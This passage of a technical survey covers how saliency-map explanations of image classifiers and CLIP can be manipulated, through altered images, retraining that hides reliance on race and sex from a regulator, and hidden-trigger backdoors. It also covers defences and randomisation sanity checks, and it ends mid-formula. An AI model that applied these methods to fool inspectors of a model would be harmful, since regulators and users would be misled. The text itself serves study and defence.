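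The ReLU is part of the reason. Sarpong and Commey explain that the output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at their edges, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the joins. For example, the two-input network $f(x) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ outputs the larger of its inputs. At $(1.001,\, 1)$ the output is 1.001 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Moving each input by 0.001, to $(1,\, 1.001)$, leaves the output at 1.001 but changes the gradient to $(0, 1)$, which reverses the saliency map.

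For a smooth function, the gradient changes by roughly $H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ records how fast each slope changes as each input changes. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that having many inputs makes this worse. Their example is the model $g(w^\top x)$, one weighted sum followed by a curved function $g$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, every gradient entry changes by the proportion

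$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

The sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$, tends to grow with the number of inputs even if the weight vector's Euclidean norm stays the same. Consistent with this, the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the larger ImageNet images, although the experiments also used different networks for the two datasets.

This model is too simple to explain everything. Its gradient entries all change by the same proportion, so the ranking of the inputs never changes, and the input change that most affects the gradient also most affects the output. Ghorbani and colleagues found that in deeper networks, the direction that most affects the map can be at right angles to the one that most affects the prediction, which lets an attacker change the map without changing the prediction.

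### Giving one image the map of another

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder goal. They chose a target map $h^t$ in advance and looked for an altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that would reproduce it. They did this by minimising

$$\big\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\big\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\big\|^2$$

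where $h$ is the explanation method and $g$ the network's output. Anders and colleagues later used nearly the same objective, with one term for the map and one for the output, to train manipulated networks. Here the network never changes and the search runs over images.

In each run, Dombrowski and colleagues picked two ImageNet photographs at random and altered one to make its saliency map match the other's. In one example, a photograph of a dog ends up with the map of a cat. They did this on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, for 100 images with each of six methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data during the backward pass.

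With all six methods, the altered images had maps that closely resembled the targets, and the alterations were hardly visible. VGG-16 assigned every altered image its original class. The second term in the objective also kept the other class probabilities nearly constant. The median length of the difference between the original and altered probability vectors was about 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues obtained comparable results for plain gradients on three other networks, and for layer-wise relevance propagation on CIFAR-10.

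### Curvature limits how far the map can move

Dombrowski and colleagues explain these results geometrically. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who must keep the output fixed can only move along the surface, so the gradient's direction changes only as fast as the surface bends. Moving 0.016 along a circular contour turns the gradient by about 90 degrees if the radius is 0.01, but hardly at all if the radius is 100.

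They made this into a bound. Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length one, so that only its direction counts. For two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface,

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in the region around them and $d$ is the distance between them along the surface. The change in the map is at most the largest curvature times the distance moved.

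The distance matters because a path along a folded surface can be much longer than the straight line between its ends. Two nearly identical images can therefore lie far apart along the surface, and the bound then allows their saliency maps to differ greatly even if the curvature is small.

For a ReLU network, the surfaces of equal output consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. The curvature at these edges is infinite, so the bound gives no protection there. In the two-input example, the contour for an output of 1.001 is L-shaped, and the two points with opposite gradients are on either side of its corner.

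### Smoothing the activation function

Rounding off the corners lowers the curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

which is almost indistinguishable from a ReLU when $\beta$ is large and bends more gently as $\beta$ falls. They prove that the largest curvature of a softplus network is at most $\beta C$, where $C$ depends on the weights. Halving $\beta$ therefore halves the limit on how much the map can change over a given distance.

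In the two-input example, softplus turns the corner of the L into a curve, with a curvature of about $0.71\beta$ at its middle. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, the gradients at the two points are about $(0.73,\, 0.27)$ and $(0.27,\, 0.73)$, which still differ substantially. With $\beta = 1$, they are $(0.50025,\, 0.49975)$ and $(0.49975,\, 0.50025)$, so the saliency map barely changes between the two points.

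The user can apply this remedy without retraining. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, and the softplus version supplies only the map. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of around one worked well. At low values of $\beta$, the maps of the manipulated images again resembled the original maps rather than the targets. They also tested an attack aimed directly at the smoothed map, which someone who knew about the smoothing could attempt. It had some effect but came less close to the target than attacks on unsmoothed maps did. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needs a separate pass through the network for each noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50 of them, whereas softplus needs only one.

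The bound explains why smoothing helps, but it does not certify any particular map. The constant $C$ comes from multiplying the weight sizes of successive layers, so it can be very large in a deep network. The bound also requires that the gradient not shrink to zero in the region. The proof covers only plain gradients, though the experiments suggest that smoothing also helps the other methods.

A smoothed map also describes a slightly different function from the original network. At $(1.001,\, 1)$ the network's output responds only to the first input, but the smoothed map with $\beta = 1$ gives both inputs almost equal weight. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a single ReLU unit, the softplus gradient is exactly the average of the ReLU gradient over random noise, so softplus smoothing has the same drawback as SmoothGrad. Whether the smoothed map is better again depends on the size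 of the changes that matter to the reader.

### Which of the two maps is wrong

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than to the explanation methods, because each map correctly gives the gradient at its own image.

This is a sound defence of the slope, but it does not help a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. If two scans look identical and get the same diagnosis with the same confidence, the reason is presumably the same, and a map that highlights different regions in each is a poor guide to it. Still, these experiments do not prove that the network used the same evidence both times, because the small alteration might have changed which regions mattered without changing the output. Testing this would require removing parts of the altered image and checking whether the prediction changed. Researchers who changed the network's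 weights did run a test of this kind.

### Changes to the weights

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, started from trained networks and trained them a little further on the objective

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_F$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_F$ is a penalty that falls as the map approaches the false one they want, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

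Their motivating case resembles the bank's. They trained a network to predict income from census data, and layer-wise relevance propagation gave high importance to race and sex. They then trained the network further with a penalty on the importance of those two inputs. The new map no longer highlighted them, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. A regulator who received only the retrained network would have no earlier map for comparison.

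The main experiments used three ImageNet networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and four kinds of false map. Three of these, called passive fooling, make the map uninformative. One highlights the border of every image, one suppresses the pixels that originally scored highest, and one moves the map's centre of mass. The fourth, called active fooling, swaps the maps of two classes, so that in a picture containing an African elephant and a fire engine, the map for "elephant" highlights the fire engine and the map for "fire engine" highlights the elephant.

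Heo and colleagues counted a map as fooled if it passed a threshold they set for each kind of manipulation. The passive rates come from 10,000 validation images and the active rates from 200 composite pictures, none of them used in the retraining. The table gives the percentage of maps fooled when the retraining targeted the same method that was used to inspect the network. LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, which they computed at a late layer.

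| False map | VGG19, Grad-CAM | VGG19, LRP | ResNet50, Grad-CAM | ResNet50, LRP | DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | DenseNet121, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the border | 89.2 | 87.5 | 97.3 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 26.6 |
| Suppress the top pixels | 96.0 | 96.3 | 99.9 | 61.5 | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| Move the centre of mass | 81.0 | 99.9 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 51.9 |
| Swap, map for elephant | 1.0 | 94.5 | 76.0 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
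| Swap, map for fire engine | 70.0 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Making a map uninformative usually worked, but making it highlight a particular wrong object, called active fooling, was much less reliable. Active fooling failed almost completely on DenseNet121, and on VGG19 the Grad-CAM attack moved the map for the fire engine but not the one for the elephant. Heo and colleagues suspect that their threshold was too strict for DenseNet121, because some of its maps did spread toward the wrong object. These failures involve only one training procedure, so they do not prove that DenseNet121 is safe, but they suggest that real networks are harder to manipulate than one might expect from the theorem of Anders and colleagues.

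Fooling one method sometimes fooled others. When Heo and colleagues trained VGG19 to highlight the border in its relevance maps, 66.8 per cent of its gradient maps also met the threshold, but only 0.8 per cent of its Grad-CAM maps did. When they targeted Grad-CAM instead, none of the gradient maps met it. Someone who compared several methods might therefore notice a disagreement, although methods also disagree on unmanipulated networks.

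Retraining reduced the share of validation images for which the network's top prediction was correct by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, and by about 1.6 on average across the 24 manipulated networks. Heo and colleagues describe the loss as around 2 points. The softmax shift does not reduce accuracy. A loss of 2 points would be easy to spot by comparing the network with the original, but a regulator who has never seen the original could not tell the loss from ordinary variation between models.

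They also tested whether adding random noise to the weights would expose the manipulation, as noise in an image can sometimes expose an adversarial example. As they added more noise to an original and a manipulated ResNet50, the accuracy of both fell in much the same way, and the false maps mostly persisted.

### Whether the retrained network uses different evidence

The retraining may have changed how the network decides, in which case the new map could accurately describe the new process. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 they had retrained to suppress the top pixels in its Grad-CAM maps. They perturbed the pixels of 10,000 images step by step and recorded how much the network's score for its prediction fell. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, perturbing them in the map's order should make the score fall quickly.

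The experiment disturbed regions of the input in three orders: by the original network's map, by the retrained network's map, and at random. With the original map, both networks' scores fell in almost exactly the same way. With the retrained network's map, both scores fell more slowly than with the random order. So the retrained network still depended on the regions the original map marked, and its own map pointed to regions that mattered less to it than randomly chosen ones.

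This is stronger evidence of an unfaithful map than any of the experiments on altered images, because it measures what the network depends on without relying on a gradient. Disturbing pixels produces unrealistic images, which makes such tests hard to interpret on their own, but here both networks received the same kinds of disturbance and responded alike. The test's main weakness is that it covers only one manipulated network, one explanation method and one kind of false map. For the other manipulated networks, some of the change in the map may reflect a real change in the evidence they use.

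Heo and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, which check whether a map changes when the network's weights change. It was still vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

### Manipulating an adversarially trained network

Heo and colleagues also tried to manipulate a robust model. They trained a ResNet50 adversarially, then continued the adversarial training with the added penalty that pushes Grad-CAM toward the image border. During the first phase, accuracy fell on ordinary images and rose on attacked ones, as usual in adversarial training. Both accuracies stayed roughly the same during the manipulation, but by the end the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the border.

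The network therefore stayed robust while its maps became false. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes adversarial training will guarantee faithful explanations, because a developer could cite a model's measured robustness as a reason to trust its maps.

The experiment still covers only one network and one kind of false map, and Heo and colleagues judged success from pictures. Grad-CAM also differs from the input gradient because it depends on how a logit responds to the network's last feature maps, and adversarial training does not directly limit that response. Even a robust model is vulnerable to the softmax shift, which Lerma and Lucas used to move Grad-CAM's highlighted region to a corner of the image. Heo and colleagues did not examine whether their retraining worked by changing the logit's response to those feature maps. Their experiment does not show that someone could manipulate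 the *pixel* gradients of a robust model just as easily.

Robust models' pixel gradients are considerably steadier than those of standard models. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard and robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet images that all four models classified correctly. They added random noise to each image and compared its gradient map before and after. The average rank correlation between the two maps, which measures how similarly they order the pixels, was about 36 times as high for the robust models as for the standard ones.

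The ratio is so large partly because the standard models' correlations were so low. A rank correlation cannot exceed 1, so a ratio of 36 means that the standard models' average was below 0.03. Noise had left their pixel rankings almost unrelated to the original ones. The robust models were more stable but less accurate, with 50.9 and 56.3 per cent on the full validation set compared with 68.9 and 75.6 per cent for the standard versions.

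The advantage did not extend to two methods Bansal and colleagues tested that hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. One slides a square patch across the picture, and the other, LIME, masks random groups of neighbouring pixels and fits a simple model to the results. Changing the patch size or LIME's random seed altered the maps of robust and standard models to a similar degree. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small changes in individual pixels, but not to the loss of whole patches.

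Random noise is a milder test than a deliberate attack on the map, and stability under noise does not contradict what Heo and colleagues found. They changed the network's weights, while Bansal and colleagues changed only the images. A network can be trained to produce wrong maps that still hardly react to noise. Stability also depends on how it is measured. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes maps sharper but can make them less stable relative to changes in the model's output.

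SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, also makes manipulation of the weights harder. When Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 to give false gradient maps, the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false only after top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's first five predictions) had fallen by about 10 points. The other manipulations lowered it by about 1 point. Changing the average slope over a whole neighbourhood requires changing the function, whereas the slope at one point is easy to change. However, the penalty in this experiment acted on the plain gradient, so retraining aimed directly at SmoothGrad might reduce accuracy less.

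Bansal and colleagues found that methods for cleaning up gradient maps can make a standard ResNet's map look more like the plain gradient of a robust ResNet. Averaging SmoothGrad over more noisy copies of the input raised the similarity by up to 1.4 times, and guided backpropagation raised it from 0.239 to 0.377 on a scale where 1 means identical. The two networks have very different accuracy under attack, so a user who sees only the cleaned maps could mistake the standard network for something closer to the robust one.

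### Vision-language models

The experiments so far concern classifiers that choose from a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a vision-language model, converts images and text into vectors and is trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It labels an image by finding the text whose vector is most similar to the image's. A common explanation map for CLIP, computed without gradients, divides the image into patches and shows how similar each patch's vector is to the vector of a given text.

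Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, changed these maps by altering the image. Their objective raises the similarity between some of the image's patches and a chosen text, and includes a term that preserves the original label. In one photograph, CLIP still predicted "bench" while its map shifted toward the ground and the wall.

They tested three sizes of CLIP on three sets of photographs. To measure the overlap between the saliency maps before and after, they took the highest-scoring patches from each map and divided the number in both groups by the number in at least one, so identical maps score 1.

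| Image set | Overlap, lowest to highest across the three models | Share of top patches that stayed on top |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 | 62 to 71 per cent |
| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 | 71 to 76 per cent |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 | 84 to 93 per cent |

The last column can be calculated from the overlap if both sets contain the same number of patches. The largest change in any class probability was 0.004. The saliency maps did shift, but only moderately, and on Flickr30k most of the map stayed where it was. The results are weaker than those of Dombrowski and colleagues, who could reproduce the map of a different photograph.

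Images altered to fool one version of CLIP also had some effect on the others. Babadi and Karimipour tested images made for one of the smaller models on the other two and found overlaps of 0.59 and 0.63, where a lower overlap means a stronger effect. Images made for the largest model transferred less well, with overlaps of 0.78 and 0.86.

Their analysis of why the attack works is less convincing. They say that the term aimed at the map drives the shift and that the terms protecting the prediction cannot do so alone. But in their own table, the version without the map term shifts the map the most, measured by overlap. Its overlap is 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full objective and 0.82 for the map term alone.

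A simpler reason may also explain why CLIP's map can change while its label stays the same. The label depends on one vector that summarises the whole image, while the map depends on separate vectors for the patches, so an attacker can try to change the patch vectors while holding the image vector fixed. The experiment therefore shows that the problem extends beyond gradients, but it provides little evidence about whether a gradient of CLIP's actual output would be equally easy to change. Babadi and Karimipour did not test any defence.

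### Defences and what they cover

Softplus smoothing protects against altered images but less well against altered weights, because the constant in the curvature bound depends on the weights, and an attacker who retrains the network controls them. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, found this weakness in networks with a hidden trigger, which behave normally until a small mark appears in the image and then give a false map, a false label or both. With softplus smoothing, the median rank correlation between the defended and the original maps was below 0.3 for Grad-CAM and a related method.

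Kadir and colleagues propose a different defence, which changes the batch normalisation layers found in many image networks. These layers rescale the activity of each channel and then apply a learned multiplier and a learned constant. They found that these learned values help the attack succeed, so at test time they replace each layer with one that only rescales the activity. They report that, without retraining, this cut the attacks' success in changing labels by about 99 per cent and the error in the maps by about 91 per cent across three kinds of attack.

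They tested it on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, using networks that rely heavily on batch normalisation layers. Removing these layers before training did not make a network immune, so an attack can use their learned values but does not need them.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, instead change what the map explains. Their recommended version of Grad-CAM, for a network with $C$ classes, replaces the logit $z_c$ with

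$$\Delta_c = z_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne c} z_j$$

which is the logit minus the average of all the others. The softmax shift cancels in this difference, so it cannot affect the map.

Piland and colleagues tested the new map on four ImageNet networks that they had retrained so that their saliency maps highlight the border of the image, much as Heo and colleagues had done. They report that the new maps match ordinary Grad-CAM on untouched networks and resist the manipulation much better on retrained ones. If so, much of the original manipulation probably lay in what the logits have in common, and users of Grad-CAM can remove that part with almost no extra computing time.

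Subtracting the average does not prevent every manipulation. Someone who knows that an inspector will use $\Delta_c$ can use it in the training penalty instead of the single logit. For input gradients, the construction of Anders and colleagues also works on a difference between logits, because it can alter one class without altering the others.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) offers guarantees for individual pixels of a saliency map when the image is altered. The method first simplifies the map to two values, "important" for a chosen percentage of the pixels and "unimportant" for the rest. It then adds random noise to 100 copies of the image and computes the simplified map for each copy. It certifies a pixel only if these maps show, with high statistical confidence, that the pixel would get the same value under more than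 75 per cent of all such noise. It abstains on the remaining pixels.

The guarantee holds for any alteration whose total length is below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ is the required share of agreement and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this gives $R = 0.10$.

That radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spread an alteration of that size evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image could change each value by only about a fifteenth of one brightness level. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels per value, so their alterations can be about 120 times as large. The certificate also covers only the smoothed, two-valued map, not the original, and holds only if the network's weights are fixed.

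Anani and colleagues tested the method on 100 images, using 12 kinds of map and five ImageNet networks. Even at this radius, they could certify almost no pixels for plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation when computed at the input pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation did better, as did RISE, which hides random parts of the image many times and averages the results.

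A certified pixel has a stable score, but that score may still be wrong. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a model can have a very stable map that points to a misleading region. Anani and colleagues found a case of this when they computed plain gradients and guided backpropagation at the last layer of ResNet-18 instead of at the pixels. Certification rates were high because the maps were almost constant, grid-like patterns. When they put pictures of different classes side by side, these maps located the picture of the target class about as well as random guessing would.

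## Tests of whether the map depends on what the model learned

A saliency map can mislead even if nobody has manipulated it. If an explanation method produces nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights, the map cannot show what the trained network learned. Adebayo and colleagues devised two randomisation tests to check for this problem. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels.

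### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for a trained network, replaced learned weights with small random numbers, and recomputed the map for the same image. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers in turn, from the output layer towards the input, until no learned weights remained. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept all the others as trained. Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 blocks. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

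The label test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. Training continued until the new network gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random and a network trained on them produced the same maps as before, the maps would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

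Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly changed in the weight test, whichever layers were random. In one example, the guided backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels changed the guided backpropagation maps, but they still covered most of the digit, so a person might well have found them plausible.

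The result for guided backpropagation needs a correction. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of both guided methods identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own run on VGG-16, randomising the last layer did not change the guided backpropagation map. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on some of the weights, but not on those that turn the network's features into a class. That is still a serious failing in an explanation of why the network chose that class.

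### Why integrated gradients both pass and fail

Integrated gradients and gradient times input passed or failed depending on which measure of similarity Adebayo and colleagues used to compare the maps. They computed Spearman rank correlations with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of the edges in them. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps of 50 images with random noise, and every measure was close to zero.

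Randomising Inception v3 from the top layer down made the signed correlation for integrated gradients and gradient times input fall to zero almost at once. The maps were still similar to the originals by the unsigned correlation, the SSIM and the edge measure. The outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks had been randomised.

The reason is that both methods multiply a slope by a pixel value, and randomising the weights doesn't change the pixel values. Suppose three pixels have values 0.1, 1 and 10, and each slope is either 1 or $-1$, depending on the weights. If we ignore signs, the scores are 0.1, 1 and 10 for every network, so the correlation between any two networks is 1. If we keep the signs, one network might give $(0.1,\, -1,\, 10)$ and another $(-0.1,\, 1,\, -10)$, which have a rank correlation of $-1$. When the signs are random, the signed correlation is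 zero on average.

Four of the same researchers had made a broader claim in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, both visually and by measurement. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* that the measured similarity was partly an artefact. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients give all of them a score of zero for any network. These shared zeros greatly raise the rank correlation between two maps. If 80 per cent of the pixels tie at zero in both maps and the rest are in unrelated orders, the correlation is still about 0.98.

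When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the unsigned correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random, but no further, because both maps still contained the pixel values. Multiplying the same image by two random lists of numbers gave an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. In maps they drew with positive and negative scores in separate colours, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as the network became random.

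Sundararajan and Taly's objection to the measurements is right, and Adebayo and colleagues reported signed correlations in the later paper. But the objection is a weaker defense of the pictures people see, which often leave out the signs. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate explanations. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that the way these maps are displayed needs more work, and said they had not shown the maps to be trustworthy. An unsigned picture may mostly show the input image, even though the signed scores behind it depend on the weights.

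*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compares integrated gradients for an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the difference between image and baseline. Without the multiplication, the SSIM between maps from the original and randomised networks was roughly half as high, and the maps looked random once the top three layers were randomised. The paper recommends that users look at both versions.

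On text, integrated gradients changed in both versions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT, a language model they had trained further to tell positive sentences from negative ones. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients scores each number, and the user adds up the scores to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores partly cancel in the sum, and the lists have no visible outline to carry over into the explanation. After randomisation, the typical similarity between the old and new explanations was close to zero. The method's failure on images therefore does not extend to all data, though this experiment covers only one language model and one task.

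### Outlines that need no training

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, so its output contains no information about a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues found this output strikingly similar to saliency maps for Inception v3. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants matched it most closely and were also the least sensitive to randomisation. Edges often coincide with the features that seem relevant to a class, so a person who expects the map to explain the prediction can easily mistake them for an explanation.

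They also worked out how a network with random weights can mark edges. Their example has one layer, which slides a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds everything up to give the output $\ell$. The gradient at the pixel in position $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p+d}$$

where $d$ runs over the nine steps from the filter's centre to its cells (including no step at all), and $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The filter is the same everywhere, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are on. In an evenly lit patch of sky, all nine are on or all nine are off, and every pixel gets the same gradient. Where sky meets roof, some are on and some are off, so the gradient there differs from its surroundings and the edge shows up in the map.

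This happens with the plain gradient and with any filter, even a random one. A recognisable outline is therefore weak evidence of learning, because the network's architecture alone can produce one. The example does not count against the gradient in general, since plain gradients of the deeper networks did change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised those networks.

### Why some methods redraw the input

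Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately redraws the input image when the network is random. Consider one small patch of the image, $y$, and a layer of random filters $w_i$, each with a random output weight $v_i$. The plain gradient and the guided version for this patch are

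$$\sum_i v_i\,\mathbb{1}[w_i^\top y > 0]\;w_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \max(v_i, 0)\,\mathbb{1}[w_i^\top y > 0]\;w_i$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}[w_i^\top y > 0]$ is 1 if the filter responds to the patch $y$ and 0 otherwise, so both sums include only filters that have a positive dot product with $y$. The average of many such random filters points along $y$. In the plain gradient, about half of the output weights are negative, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the contributions with negative weights, and the rest add up to a copy of the patch. This happens at every patch, whichever class the user asks about.

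The copy needs many filters relative to the size of the patch. For a 3 by 3 colour patch, which has 27 values, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. Convolutional networks produce such clear pictures because each filter covers only a small patch. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat, while a random network with 4,096 hidden units, each connected to the whole photograph, produced only noise.

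Training partly changes the guided backpropagation map. The first layer of a trained network responds mostly to edges, so it filters out patches without them, and later convolutional layers filter out more. The map shows the parts of the image that remain. Nie and colleagues found that VGG-16 gave almost the same map whether its final, fully connected layers were trained or random. They also altered a picture of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed drastically, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

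Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in layer-wise relevance propagation. One popular form of the method passes back only positive contributions. Going back through a layer then amounts to multiplying the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends to map every starting point to the same direction. For example, suppose that each layer multiplies two relevance scores by

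$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

An explanation of one class starts from $(1, 0)$ and an explanation of another from $(0, 1)$. After one layer they are $(0.6,\, 0.4)$ and $(0.4,\, 0.6)$. After three layers they are $(0.504,\, 0.496)$ and $(0.496,\, 0.504)$, and further layers bring them closer. The class makes almost no difference by the time the scores reach the pixels. Sixt and colleagues proved that the scores converge this way for a broad set of non-negative matrices.

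They saw the same in practice. On one photograph, the maps for VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" classes were almost identical. They also replaced the relevance scores at a late layer with random numbers and passed these back on 200 images. For most methods that modify the backward pass, two unrelated sets of random numbers produced nearly the same map. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores mix, and the form of relevance propagation that equals gradient times input. Versions that put more weight on negative contributions converged less but gave noisier maps. Gradients use weights of both signs, so they do not converge in this way.

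Sixt and colleagues think few people had noticed this partly because most benchmark photographs contain one labelled object. A map that always marks the most prominent object looks right when there is only one object to mark.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, brought both mechanisms under one account. They proved that a whole family of methods, including guided backpropagation and the positive-only form of relevance propagation, approximately returns the input image in a random network with one hidden layer. They measure the resemblance between a map $R$ and the input $x$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

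$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x\rangle}{\|R\|\,\|x\|}$$

and call it alignment. They see the results as a reason to read the maps differently. On their view, a map shows what information from the input the model uses, not how important each pixel is. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that trained filters remove parts of the image, but it would be generous to call the map of a *random* network a picture of the information behind its decisions.

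Zheng and colleagues took the alignment measure from research on robust models, which uses it to compare gradients with images. Their theorem is a reason for caution in that research too, since a map can reach high alignment in a network that has learned nothing. A robust model's alignment must come from its weights, because nobody has changed the backward pass, but the alignment score alone does not distinguish such a model from one that has learned nothing.

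### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method may fail the test because of the task it is tested on. In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A random network may respond mainly to the digit because everything else is black, and a correct map for a trained network should also mark the digit. The two maps are then similar even if the method works correctly.

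They therefore designed tasks for which a trained and a random network ought to have different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In the last, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the picture from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation's maps differed clearly between the random and trained networks in all of these tasks. In the paired pictures, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures.

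Yona and Greenfeld's conclusion that the original results give no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation seems too strong. They judged the maps by eye from a few examples, and their tasks let a network ignore one kind of object. If the convolutional layers learned to filter out baboons, the theory of Nie and colleagues would also predict a map that shows only the espresso. A harder test is to compare maps of the same picture for two classes that the network has learned to recognise. Guided backpropagation did badly when Nie and colleagues made this comparison on 10,000 ImageNet images with randomly chosen pairs of classes. Its maps differed far less between classes than plain gradient maps did.

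The experiments show that a map can stay similar after randomisation for reasons other than a flaw in the explanation method, and that a method that fails on one task may not fail on another. Both methods pass on these tasks, so the test does not help to choose between them.

### Randomising from the top and rewarding noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, object to ranking methods by the similarity scores. Several of them had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly in such rankings. They started from conflicting test results. Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation scored worse than plain gradients when the researchers randomised the weights, but better when they blurred the highest-scoring patches of the image and measured how far the prediction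 fell.

Part of the explanation is that the similarity scores favour noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$, the part of the SSIM that compares their patterns is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

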